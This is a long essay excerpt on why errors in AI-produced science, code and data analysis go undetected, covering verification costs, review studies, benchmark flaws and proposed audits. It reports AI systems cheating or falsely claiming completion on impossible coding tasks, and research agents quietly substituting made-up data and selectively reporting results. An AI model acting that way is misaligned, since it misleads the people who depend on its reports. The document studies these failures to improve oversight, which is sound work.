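cost to verify = *w* × *t*(*i*) / *S*

*K* combines computing power with the knowledge that AI systems can draw on, *w* is the wage, and *S* is human experts' accumulated experience. *t*(*i*) is the time before anyone finds out whether the work was right, which may be milliseconds for a program that fails to compile and years for an investment in a new company. A long wait makes verification expensive even if the check itself is quick, because someone remains responsible for a possible mistake until then. Experience makes verification cheaper, because an expert can often foresee how the work will turn out.

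A company automates a task if doing so costs less than the wage, and it can afford to verify the result if verification costs less than some budget *B*. The "verifiable share" is the share of tasks that meet both conditions. Some tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to use AI for these too, because a company keeps the gains from unverified work while much of the risk falls on other people.

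More computing power lowers the cost of automating tasks but not the cost of verifying them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people can afford to verify the easiest 40% of tasks. When AI systems can do the easiest 30%, people can verify all of their work. When AI systems can do 80%, people can verify half of that work, and when they can do everything, people can verify only 40%. Verifiable AI work grows from 30% to 40% of all tasks but becomes a much smaller share of what AI systems do.

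The amount itself falls only if people's capacity to check also falls. Catalini and colleagues think this could happen because experts learn much of their judgement by doing routine work early in their careers, and AI is taking over that work. In their model, experience grows with hands-on work and deliberate practice and fades at a steady rate. If experience halves, verification costs twice as much, so the longest a company can afford to wait for results also halves. A company that could verify work whose results take four years to appear could then verify only work whose results appear within two. Simulated practice could replace some of the lost experience, and better monitoring could reveal mistakes sooner.

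The model is too optimistic in counting a task as verifiable once someone can afford to check it, since Wen's evaluators did check the programs and still accepted many wrong ones. It is also too pessimistic in assuming that unverified AI work adds nothing to useful output. Much of that work may be good, as a lot of unchecked human work is. How fast the verifiable share shrinks also depends on how much tools can reduce the cost of checking, which the model leaves open.

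### Training on correct answers, and better models

Training selects for convincing errors to the extent that what it rewards differs from what is correct. Wen and colleagues tested this by rewarding models only when their answers were right or their programs passed every test in the benchmark. The models became more accurate, and the rate at which people accepted their wrong outputs rose much less than before. On the questions, the models' explanations were generally unconvincing, because training had not rewarded convincing ones, and evaluators often said they were unsure. On the programs, evaluators' confidence became a better guide to whether their judgments were right.

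This is good evidence for both the problem and the remedy. The repeat experiment by Chandna and colleagues also supports the remedy, since their model became much more accurate once it had the information it needed to answer. If a model can earn more reward by answering correctly, it has less incentive to give answers that only sound correct.

An automatic check is not enough by itself, though. The reward that produced the misleading programs was also automatic, and it used only two easy tests. When the researchers used the full set of tests instead, most of the effect went away. The size of the effect depended on how much of correctness the tests covered. Developers whose tests cover little can therefore expect the same kind of selection they would get from hurried raters.

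Much important work has no complete set of tests. Some people in the industry expect that training models on a wide enough range of checkable tasks will also make them good at the rest, and models have become good at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues don't find this example reassuring, because people are reliable judges of writing and human feedback may have taught models to write well without help from checkable tasks. They also point out that if nobody can judge the work on a task, nobody can measure whether a skill has carried over to it.

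Stronger models may also make fewer mistakes. In the invented example, if a better model made 5 subtle errors per 1,000 outputs instead of 25, about 5 flawed outputs would get through the same review instead of 23. This is probably the best reason for optimism, because it doesn't require anyone to catch more errors.

Strong models still misbehave when they can't do a task. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests of their own models on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. Impossible tasks are an extreme test, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary work. They are more relevant if people keep giving better models harder work, which would keep the models near the limit of what they can do.

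Heavier use could also cancel out the gains. If a new model makes a fifth as many subtle errors per output, but people use it for ten times as much work, the total doubles. To find out whether errors are becoming rarer, researchers could take accepted work from several generations of models, give experts as long as they need to recheck it, and count the errors the original reviewers missed.

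## Undetected errors in AI-produced science

Reviewers also miss serious errors in research by people, so a miss rate for AI-written research is hard to interpret without the rate for human-written research. Medical journals have measured the human rate by planting errors in papers and counting how many the reviewers report. *Who reviews the reviewers?* (Baxt et al., 1998) describes such a test at an emergency medicine journal. The 203 reviewers found about a third of the ten major errors in an invented manuscript, and 68% did not notice that its results failed to support its conclusions.

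Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger test at the BMJ, a general medical journal. They recruited 607 reviewers and sent them three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors planted in it. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on peer review and predatory publishers. On average, reviewers found 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers, or 29% to 33%. Some reviewers were trained after the first paper, either face to face or with a self-taught package, but it made little difference. A review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, likewise concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

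These figures may exaggerate how much reviewers miss, since someone who has found one fatal flaw might not list the rest. But the BMJ reviewers who didn't reject the papers found fewer errors than those who did. Fewer than 40% of them reported the error that reviewers caught most often, which was that the trial had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way.

Journals usually ask several people to review a paper. If three reviewers each independently caught 30% of the errors, together they would catch about 66%. The real figure is probably lower, since reviewers caught the same error most often in all three BMJ papers.

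### Flaws that don't show in the paper

AI systems can now write whole research papers. The AI Scientist, built by the company Sakana AI with university researchers, comes up with an idea, runs the experiments on a computer and writes up the results. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, 2026) entered three of its manuscripts in a workshop at a leading machine learning conference, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. They scored one of the three highly enough for acceptance.

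That is a low bar, because the workshop accepts 70% of submissions and the researchers had picked the most promising outputs by hand. They judged none of the three good enough for the main conference. They also report that the system often implements a paper's main idea incorrectly and gets citations wrong.

Other researchers found more basic faults in an earlier test of The AI Scientist. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that five of the system's twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors, and that four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. Readers can find such errors by comparing a paper's numbers with the experiment's output, but may miss them if they have only the paper.

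In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) measured how much difference this makes. They studied two systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, on a puzzle they had invented so that the models could not have memorised the answers. The puzzle was to label rows of coloured shapes "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule. Each system had to devise a method for learning the rule, test the method and write a paper about it.

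To catch a system that trained on the test answers, the researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that a method that hadn't used those answers could not score much above 80% or 70%. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah's *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), an earlier version of the study, lists 20 runs for each system. The AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 100% in three of its runs and 97% in a fourth. It had replaced the researchers' data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, rather than looking at the test answers. Its papers sometimes didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and disclosed neither. The researchers knew that a score of 100% was impossible because they had set the limit themselves, but to anyone else it would have looked like a very good result.

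Both systems also exaggerated their success by reporting experiments selectively. Researchers should use test data only once, after they have settled on a method, because the best score out of many attempts is partly luck. Suppose 20 useless methods each guess the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. They will get about 50 right on average, but the best will typically get about 59. If a paper reports only that method, readers will think it works modestly better than guessing.

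Luo and colleagues tested for this by taking five finished experiments, ranked from best to worst, and reversing the order of their test scores, so that the method that did worst in training had the best test score. After the swap, The AI Scientist v2 picked this method in 49% of trials, up from 0%, and Agent Laboratory picked it in 10%, up from 1%. Neither result requires an intention to deceive, because each system uses a language model to judge its own experiments, and that model had access to the test scores.

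The systems also chose benchmarks (standard datasets for testing a method) poorly. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list more than 80% of the time. The AI Scientist v2 made 18% of its choices from the easiest group when the list gave no scores, and 47% when the list included the best score anyone had achieved on each dataset. Someone reading a paper that reports good results on four datasets can't tell how its author chose them.

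### Auditing the paper and auditing the work

Luo and colleagues then tried to detect these flaws with an automatic auditor, a language model with written instructions for spotting each kind. They tested it on a set of projects, half of them flawed and half sound. When it saw only the paper, it was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. When it also saw the code and a log of everything the system had done, it was right 81.5% of the time.

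The earlier version of the study used a somewhat less accurate auditor (51.4% and 74.0%) but gives a fuller breakdown. Each cell below shows how often the auditor reported a flaw, first in projects that had it and then in projects that did not.

| Flaw | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | 67%, 52% | 87%, 42% |
| Test data used in training | 47%, 56% | 83%, 22% |
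| Misleading measure of success | 42%, 44% | 76%, 29% |
| Selective reporting | 32%, 25% | 67%, 27% |

From the paper alone, this auditor could not check for two of these flaws, training on test data and using misleading measures. It was slightly less likely to object to a project with either flaw than to one without it. With the logs and code, it could check for both. A more expert reader would probably struggle with the paper alone too, because a statement that the test data was kept separate reads the same whether or not the code kept it separate.

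The gap therefore has less to do with reviewers' skill than with what journals send them. Many of these errors are uncheckable only in the mildest degree described earlier, since the evidence exists and someone just has to ask for it. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the full logs and code for any research that an AI system did on its own.

Giving the auditor the logs and code would help, but it would also create work. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 submitted papers are flawed, and that a journal accepts every paper the earlier auditor passes. At its average rates, the auditor would pass about 554 if it saw only the papers, and 53 of those (9.6%) would be flawed, close to the 10% expected if the journal accepted papers at random. With the logs and code, it would pass about 652, of which 22 (3.3%) would be flawed. It would also raise 270 false alarms that someone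 would have to investigate.

The exact figures call for some caution. The auditor was told which flaws to look for, and no human reviewers took part, so the study doesn't show how well people would do with the same records. Some flaws had arisen naturally, but the researchers created all the cases of leaked test data and misleading measures by altering sound projects. For the earlier version, they also altered the logs to match, so the logs were certain to contain evidence of these flaws. The AI Scientist v2 also wrote its code with o3-mini, a now well-outdated OpenAI model. Newer models might follow a research plan more faithfully, but a better model alone would not stop a system from choosing experiments by their test scores if its design still rewarded that.

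### More results than two people could review

Logs are useful only if someone has time to examine them. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University describe giving groups of ordinary coding agents a research topic or a whole field, access to the literature and computing tools, and a standing instruction to keep making correct and useful progress. The researchers supplied no scientific ideas, and a fresh agent reviewed each result.

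Within weeks, the agents had written research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas, including optimisation, thermodynamics and catalysis. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate it would take them months to review it all. They found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, and a proof assistant has confirmed several results. They don't claim everything is correct or new, and they say they may lack the ability as well as the time to judge some results.

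This is the best evidence in favour of the agents, and it deserves some weight because two specialists looked for major errors in work from their own fields and found none. How much weight depends on how many results they checked, how they chose them and how good they are at catching errors. For example, if nearly 10% of the results in a collection are flawed, a perfect checker who examines 30 at random will still find nothing wrong about one time in 20. If the checker catches only a third of errors, as the medical reviewers did, there is the same chance of finding nothing wrong when nearly 30% are flawed.

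Gusev and Bernal Neira see a more general problem. Scientific publishing relies on authors to check their own work before reviewers check it again. When one person can produce more than they can read, no one has done that first check. They cite a survey of 637 American and British scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group. Of those who save time by using AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. This may reflect diligence, but it also suggests that about half spend a quarter or less.

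Large numbers of papers could also make reviewers less careful. Liu and colleagues model this as a game in which authors either write papers designed to pass review or do riskier exploratory work, and reviewers either check carefully or rely on superficial signs of quality. As more authors write papers designed to pass review, reviewers have more work and more reason to check less carefully, which makes such papers even more likely to succeed. Under some conditions, this cycle continues until nearly all authors write such papers and nearly all reviewers rely on superficial signs.

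In one of the paper's numerical examples, the value of the accepted work falls by 40% while the number of publications stays the same, so anyone counting publications would miss the decline. But the researchers invented the inputs, and the loss depends on their assumption that papers designed to pass review are worth less. When they assume instead that such papers are worth twice as much as before, the same change in behaviour benefits science. The model shows how a decline could go unnoticed, but it isn't evidence that one is happening.

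### Two papers that experts rejected

Other recent research by AI has failed in ways that were easy to see. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing power for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

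Kirgis and colleagues chose this method because ordinary conference reviewing is unreliable. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same submissions, and they disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. If the conference had repeated the process, it would have rejected about half of the papers it accepted. An AI-written paper might therefore be accepted by luck, particularly if the AI's developers submitted several and reported only the success.

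The original authors rejected both AI papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small datasets that they had assembled by hand or generated themselves. They then presented weak negative results as substantial findings. The reviewers complained that the choice of data was unprincipled and that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. Kirgis and colleagues got similar results when they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

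AI reviewers noticed many of the same problems. The agents had sent their drafts for automatic review dozens of times, and their own review process never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. These errors were checkable, and the AI reviewers caught them before any person read the papers, which is good evidence against the idea that poor AI research always looks convincing.

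The human reviewers, though, had spent months on the same question, which few reviewers have done. One of their complaints was that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence, a fault that 68% of reviewers missed in Baxt's experiment. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers also knew an AI system had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. With only two papers, it's hard to say how typical this is.

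Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major errors in weeks of AI work, while the experts in Kirgis and colleagues' study rejected both of the papers they read. Those experts were judging whether the papers were worth publishing at a leading conference, and a result can be correct without meeting that standard. Gusev and Bernal Neira also let their agents explore a field freely and pursue whatever they could solve, whereas Kirgis and colleagues set a fixed question. Much of the swarms' work was theoretical, and a proof or calculation can often settle whether a theoretical result is right. The rejected papers depended on choices about data and experiments, which are closer to the fuzzy tasks described earlier.

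Neither study provides much evidence about work that is good enough to be accepted but subtly wrong. The rejected papers were too weak to mislead the experts who read them, and no one has yet reviewed most of the swarms' output.

### The errors that no one can plant

Researchers can only plant errors that they recognise as errors. Planted-error studies can therefore measure how often other people overlook those errors, but not how often everyone overlooks an error.

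Suppose a collection of AI-written papers contains 30 familiar errors, such as biased assignment, and 10 that follow from a false assumption shared by the whole field. An experiment with planted errors might show that reviewers catch a third of the familiar kind. The result would be the same whether the shared assumption had caused no errors or 500, so it can't be used to estimate how many there are.

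Even for familiar errors, reviewers may catch planted ones at a different rate from natural ones. Researchers might plant blatant errors so that no one can dispute them, in which case real errors would be harder to catch. But few real papers contain nine major errors, and a reviewer might find an error more easily if it were the only one. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study with no planted errors, in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. That is lower than the BMJ figure, but leaving out a detail is a different kind of fault from using a bad method, and the study could count only deficiencies that someone had found.

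The study by Luo and colleagues goes a little further, because some of its flaws arose on their own. The researchers discovered one kind by accident when they were looking for systems that trained on the test answers and found systems that had quietly replaced the data. They then added this flaw to the auditor's list. The discovery is encouraging because it shows that a well-designed experiment can expose a flaw no one had thought to look for. It also suggests that the original list of four flaws was incomplete, and there is no particular reason to think the list of five is complete.

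A journal can retract or correct a paper only after someone has found a fault in it. If journals retract few AI-written papers, the work may be sound, or hardly anyone may have rechecked it. A withdrawal, in turn, does not necessarily mean that anyone found a fault. Yamada and colleagues withdrew the AI Scientist's successful workshop paper before publication only because they had agreed in advance to withdraw all their submissions, whatever the reviewers decided.

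Even counting the retractions caused by AI errors will be difficult. Gusev and Bernal Neira say that many researchers already use AI models for this kind of work but mostly do so quietly. If a paper doesn't mention that an AI system did the analysis, its retraction notice may not either, in which case the mistake will be recorded as an ordinary human one.

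## Undetected errors in AI-written code and data analysis

Programmers can check their work by running it. A typical test gives a program an input and compares the result with the answer the programmer expects. A large project may have thousands of these tests, which run automatically whenever someone proposes a change. They catch many mistakes but can miss cases like the empty list that crashed the sorting program.

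Programmers can't test every input, so they pick a few that seem likely to cause trouble. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers, for example, has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need nearly 600 years to try them all. The expected answers in a test also depend on how the test's writer understood the task. If an AI agent misunderstands a task and writes both the program and its tests, the program can pass every test and still do the wrong thing.

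### From merge to discovery

Bodkin and colleagues describe a hypothetical defect that gets past these checks. A research team uses agents to write most of a program that trains many versions of an AI model, scores them and passes the best one to other teams. The score combines accuracy, safety and a set of regression tests, which check that older abilities still work. When a training run stops early, the program fills in the missing results with the median of the completed runs, but the team leader believes it leaves that run out.

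With made-up scores and equal weights, the ranking might look like this:

| Training run | Accuracy | Regression tests | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 92 | 90 | 87.3 |
| B | 82 | 90 | 88 | 86.7 |
| C | 84 | 88 | 92 | 88.0 |
| D (stopped early) | 86 | 90, filled in | 90, filled in | 88.7 |

Run D wins, although nobody has measured its safety. The team's automated tests all pass, and a colleague has reviewed every code change. In the original example, an auditor finds the fault by asking how the program handles runs that stop early.

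Without that question, the fault could stay in the program for months. It has no effect until a run stops early and scores well on the part it finished. Another team then builds a product on the untested model. If the product misbehaves, that team will probably suspect its own work first, and by the time anyone looks at the scoring program, other people may have changed it hundreds of times. Until then, the fault is a latent error, meaning one that is already in use but whose effects no one has noticed.

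### Twice as many changes at one company

Nobody knows how often errors in AI-written code and data analysis go undetected, but the conditions for it are becoming more common. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and merging it adds the change to the shared code.

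By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The median change had grown from 35 lines to 61, and the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI. Total pull requests had risen by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers had risen by a factor of only 1.5.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
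|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automatic AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total amount of careful review increased, even though its share fell. The company now handles about 310 pull requests for every 100 it used to handle. The number with a reviewer's written comment rose from 39 to about 65, but the number that no other person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

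He and colleagues looked for signs that this had let more defects through. The share of pull requests that rolled back an earlier change fell slightly. The share that developers merged gradually fell from 91% to 85%. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than to start a new feature there.

Like the fall in Google's rollbacks, the flat revert rate could mean either that quality held up or that people noticed a smaller share of the defects. For example, if 40 of every 1,000 changes used to be defective, and developers noticed and reverted half of these, they reverted 20. If 80 are now defective and developers notice a quarter, they still revert 20, but the number of unnoticed errors has tripled from 20 to 60.

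There is some reason to think quality held up. If weaker review had let through many serious failures, customers and engineers would probably have noticed some of them within months. He and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures are "short-horizon proxies" that miss defects, incidents and how hard the code is to maintain. The AI share of pull requests also rose fastest after November 2025, so many of the AI-written changes had been in use for less than six months when the study ended.

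He and colleagues estimate that AI use multiplied the number of bug fixes per developer by 2.6, compared with 1.8 for pull requests of all kinds. Developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new AI-written code. The researchers could not tell which, because they did not have the company's records of reported problems. With those records, someone could trace each defect to the change that introduced it and compare AI-written with human-written changes of the same age.

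Other studies have measured whether AI-written code is harder to maintain. He and several of the same colleagues had previously studied open-source projects (whose code anyone can read) that adopted the AI editor Cursor, and found that the projects' code became more complex over the long term. Their review of other research cites studies in which AI-written code added technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes slower or riskier) and needed more rewriting. It also cites a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble extending code that other people had written with AI than code written without it. Complexity and rewriting are warning signs, but neither measures whether the code is correct.

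### Fewer comments per line

The company may be unusual, because it gave its engineers unlimited AI tools and a public target. Bodkin and colleagues looked for a similar change across 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared January to March 2024, before agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026.

They counted the comments that human reviewers attached to particular lines of code, up to 20 per reviewer on each pull request, and divided the total by the number of lines added or deleted. They included only merged pull requests that a person other than the author had reviewed, and ignored anything that happened more than eight weeks after submission. They identified AI-written changes by the traces that agents leave, such as a standard signature in the record of a change. This misses a lot of AI use, so their figure of 17% of pull requests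 by mid-2026 is a minimum.

In early 2024, reviewers made 3.96 comments per thousand lines. By June 2026, they made 1.44 on changes with traces of AI use and 1.82 on the rest. Among pull requests without such traces, the share that received any review barely changed, staying just under 80%.

The fall in comments per line overstates the fall in reviewers' effort. The underlying totals work out to about 1.45 comments per reviewed pull request in early 2024 and about 1.1 in June 2026, a drop of about a quarter. Over the same period, the average change grew from about 370 lines to about 600 for changes without traces of AI use and about 770 for those with them. Most of the decline in comments per line therefore comes from longer changes. The line count also includes automatically generated files, which reviewers often have good reason to skip.

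Longer changes matter because the same review effort has to cover more lines that could contain mistakes. But review comments are a rough measure of attention, because a reviewer can read a change closely and find nothing to say.

Other evidence on how closely people review AI-written code is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared five agents and found that pull requests from four of them received more comments on average than those written by people, although developers merged the agents' work faster. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people had written with AI were closed without explicit review. It also found that AI-assisted pull requests from developers who did not own the code they were changing were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members of the project. Outsiders' changes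 are usually approved more slowly and checked more closely, because outsiders are more likely to misunderstand how a program works.

Bodkin and colleagues found the largest drop in human review among 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. Much of that drop may come from a few very busy repositories, because the rate was still 44% in repositories active throughout. Bodkin and colleagues did not check how much of this code AI had written.

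### What developers learn when they use AI

Reviewers also need to understand the code they read. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI use affects this understanding in randomized experiments with developers learning an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code). Some developers could use AI while they learned and others could not, and everyone then took a test without it.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) summarises results for 52 developers, in which those who had used AI scored 17% lower than those who had not, and were not significantly faster at the learning task. The gap in scores was 0.74 standard deviations, so if the scores followed a bell curve, the average AI user did worse than about 77% of those who worked without it. If AI use had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about once in 100 experiments. The people who delegated the work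 to AI did worst.

Shen and Tamkin found that AI use impaired developers' grasp of concepts and their ability to read and debug code, all of which reviewers need. But the experiment was small and tested people on something they had only just learned. An engineer who has worked on a program for ten years may lose little by letting an agent make routine changes to it.

Mitchell and colleagues are less confident that experience protects people. They cite evidence that experts also rely too much on AI, particularly just outside their own field, such as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in a new language. They connect this to an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when it fails. Some engineers already rarely read the code. Bodkin and colleagues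 quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

### Errors in the tests used to grade AI

An error in a measuring instrument can spread widely through data analysis, because everyone who uses the instrument gets the same wrong reading. Three well-known benchmarks for AI models had errors of this kind. These errors are useful because experts eventually counted them, which rarely happens with ordinary work. They don't show how often AI systems make mistakes, because people wrote the problems or adapted them from other people's code.

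The first was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each problem asks a model to fix a fault in real software, and a fix counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI created the set because an earlier version contained unfair tests, and three experts independently reviewed each problem. AI companies routinely reported their models' scores on it when they released new models. OpenAI also considered tracking progress in programming part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models.

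Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it had audited were seriously flawed. In one, the tests looked for a function named "get_annotation", which the instructions never mentioned, and therefore rejected many correct solutions. OpenAI ran the audit because the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it wanted to know whether flaws in the benchmark or limits in the models explained the remaining failures.

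OpenAI audited only problems that one of its models had often failed. This helps find tests that reject correct answers, but it is likely to miss tests that accept wrong ones, because a model can pass those with a wrong answer. The models had also seen some of the solutions during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions alone. The scores were therefore too low on some problems and too high on others.

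OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. A day later, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems from the benchmark, done with Claude's help. The most common fault was that the tests were too lenient. For example, one problem asked for a way to register on a website with an invitation but no email address, but both of its tests supplied one. In another problem, the tests required the wrong answer because they had been copied from the original software before its developers fixed a bug.

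OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in July. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public problems are broken. An automated process flagged 27.4% of them, and human reviewers flagged 34.1%. The largest difference was in lenient tests, which the reviewers identified as the main fault in 9.4% of all problems and the automated process in 4.1%.

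By then, the best models were passing 80.3% of the problems. Even if the 19.7% they failed were all broken, the models must also have passed broken problems that made up at least 8% of the benchmark by the automated count, or 14% by the human one. Some of those passes may have been correct solutions that happened to satisfy an unfair test. Others may have been incomplete solutions that a lenient test accepted, and no one has a reason to look for those when the score is high.

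Outsiders had noticed problems earlier. A commenter on the LessWrong post had audited the whole benchmark and reported the faults to its maintainers, but got no reply. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the software's records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

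Errors can go undetected even in mathematics, where experts can usually agree on the answer. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that the research organisation Epoch AI introduced in late 2024, after expert mathematicians had written and vetted them. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors, as it recalls in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. After people had checked the flags, Epoch AI put the figure at 42% in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). It corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12.

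The errors had therefore gone largely unnoticed for about a year and a half, and their true number was six times the original estimate. People used the scores throughout that time. OpenAI had paid for 300 of the problems, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains. Researchers also cited the results. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), for example, gives GPT-5's pre-correction score of 24.83%.

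In all three cases, expert review had been too optimistic, but experts found the errors once they had a reason to look and enough time. AI also helped to find them, and OpenAI says that better models have made flaws in benchmarks much easier to detect. This should also help with other kinds of analysis, provided that someone pays for a second look. Benchmarks get more scrutiny than most work because companies compete over the scores. Few people would spend months rechecking a hospital's internal analysis of its waiting times.

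### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to make sure people at AI companies still understand the work they approve. An independent auditor chooses a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, and studies it without telling the people responsible. The auditor then calls them to a meeting at short notice and asks them to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. The people being questioned can use AI to find and display files, but not to answer the questions.

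Every important part of the work must have at least one person who understands it. No one has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since that is beyond current science. If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem. A department that fails repeatedly can lose its permission to release anything.

The auditors would check only a sample. If a fraction *p* of a company's work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is:

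1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. With a failure rate of 5%, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. The method is therefore good at revealing that a company has lost track of much of its own work, but much less likely to find a single badly understood program.

Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that no one has tried these audits, and that the auditors might depend on the companies they judge. A more basic doubt is that people can understand work without realizing it is wrong. In the scoring program described earlier, the audit catches the error because the team leader's explanation contradicts the code. If he had known that the program filled in missing results and thought this was reasonable, he could have explained the code correctly and passed the audit.

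The proposal includes a case much like this. An engineer notices that a model's score on one test has swung by six points, runs the test again, gets a normal result and reports that one. When the auditors ask why he excluded the first result, he admits he can't justify it. His analysis is flawed, but the team passes, with advice to be more rigorous. Bodkin and colleagues chose this rule because they want a failing grade to mean only that people have lost understanding, and because they think engineers will be more honest if admitting a mistake doesn't count against them.

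This is a reasonable choice for an audit of people, but it means a pass is not evidence that the results are right. Understanding probably still helps, because someone who knows how a program works is more likely to notice when it goes wrong. To measure how much it helps, a second team in a trial could recheck the audited work in detail and compare the number of errors in work that passed and work that failed.

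## Whether AI reviewers and formal proof can catch what people miss

Comprehension audits rely on people to check AI work, but other AI systems can check it too. A model can read a long report in minutes and doesn't tire after a hundred of them. If AI reviewers caught most of the errors that people miss, the first step of the argument would largely fail, because few errors would be uncheckable for anyone who could afford to run a second model.

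### Critique, decomposition and debate

The simplest method is critique, in which one model looks for faults in another's work and a person decides whether each fault is real. This depends on errors being easier to confirm than to find. A statistician might read the analysis of a drug trial for hours without noticing that it drops all the high blood readings. If a model points her to the line that does this, she can confirm it in a minute, though she may still not know whether dropping the readings was right.

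Decomposition splits a task into pieces small enough to check. A reviewer who can't check a 100,000-line program in one sitting can still check one function against a description of what it should do. This works less well when each piece is reasonable and the error comes from how they combine. In the scoring program described earlier, one piece filled in missing results with the median and another picked the run with the best average. A reviewer would have to consider both to see that a run could be picked without anyone having measured its safety.

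In a debate, two models defend opposite answers before a human judge, and training rewards the one that the judge believes. If one model claims that an analysis is sound, the other can win by finding its weakest step. The first model must then defend that step, and the argument narrows until the judge only has to decide a small question she can understand. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. But a debater can only expose errors that it can find, so if both models share a false assumption, neither will bring it up. The judge may also reward the more persuasive model even when it is wrong, which is also a problem with training on human ratings.

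Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, tested a form of decomposition. They planted errors in papers from eight fields and had AI systems review them. One system, OpenAIReview, splits a paper into passages and has a model check each one against its neighbours and a running summary of the paper so far. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it caught 71.6% of the errors, compared with 59.8% when the same model reviewed each paper in one go. A cheaper model improved from 31.0% to 55.8%. Part of the gain is probably because the system makes more comments and so has more chances to hit an error.

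*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) tested something a little like debate on 72 statistics projects by graduate students. One version of the AI reviewer challenged each of its own objections and kept only those that survived. It raised 32.5% of the issues that human reviewers had raised, compared with 32.3% for a version with no special instructions. This is a weak test, because such a challenge is mainly meant to remove false objections, which the study's main measure doesn't count.

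### The errors that every system missed

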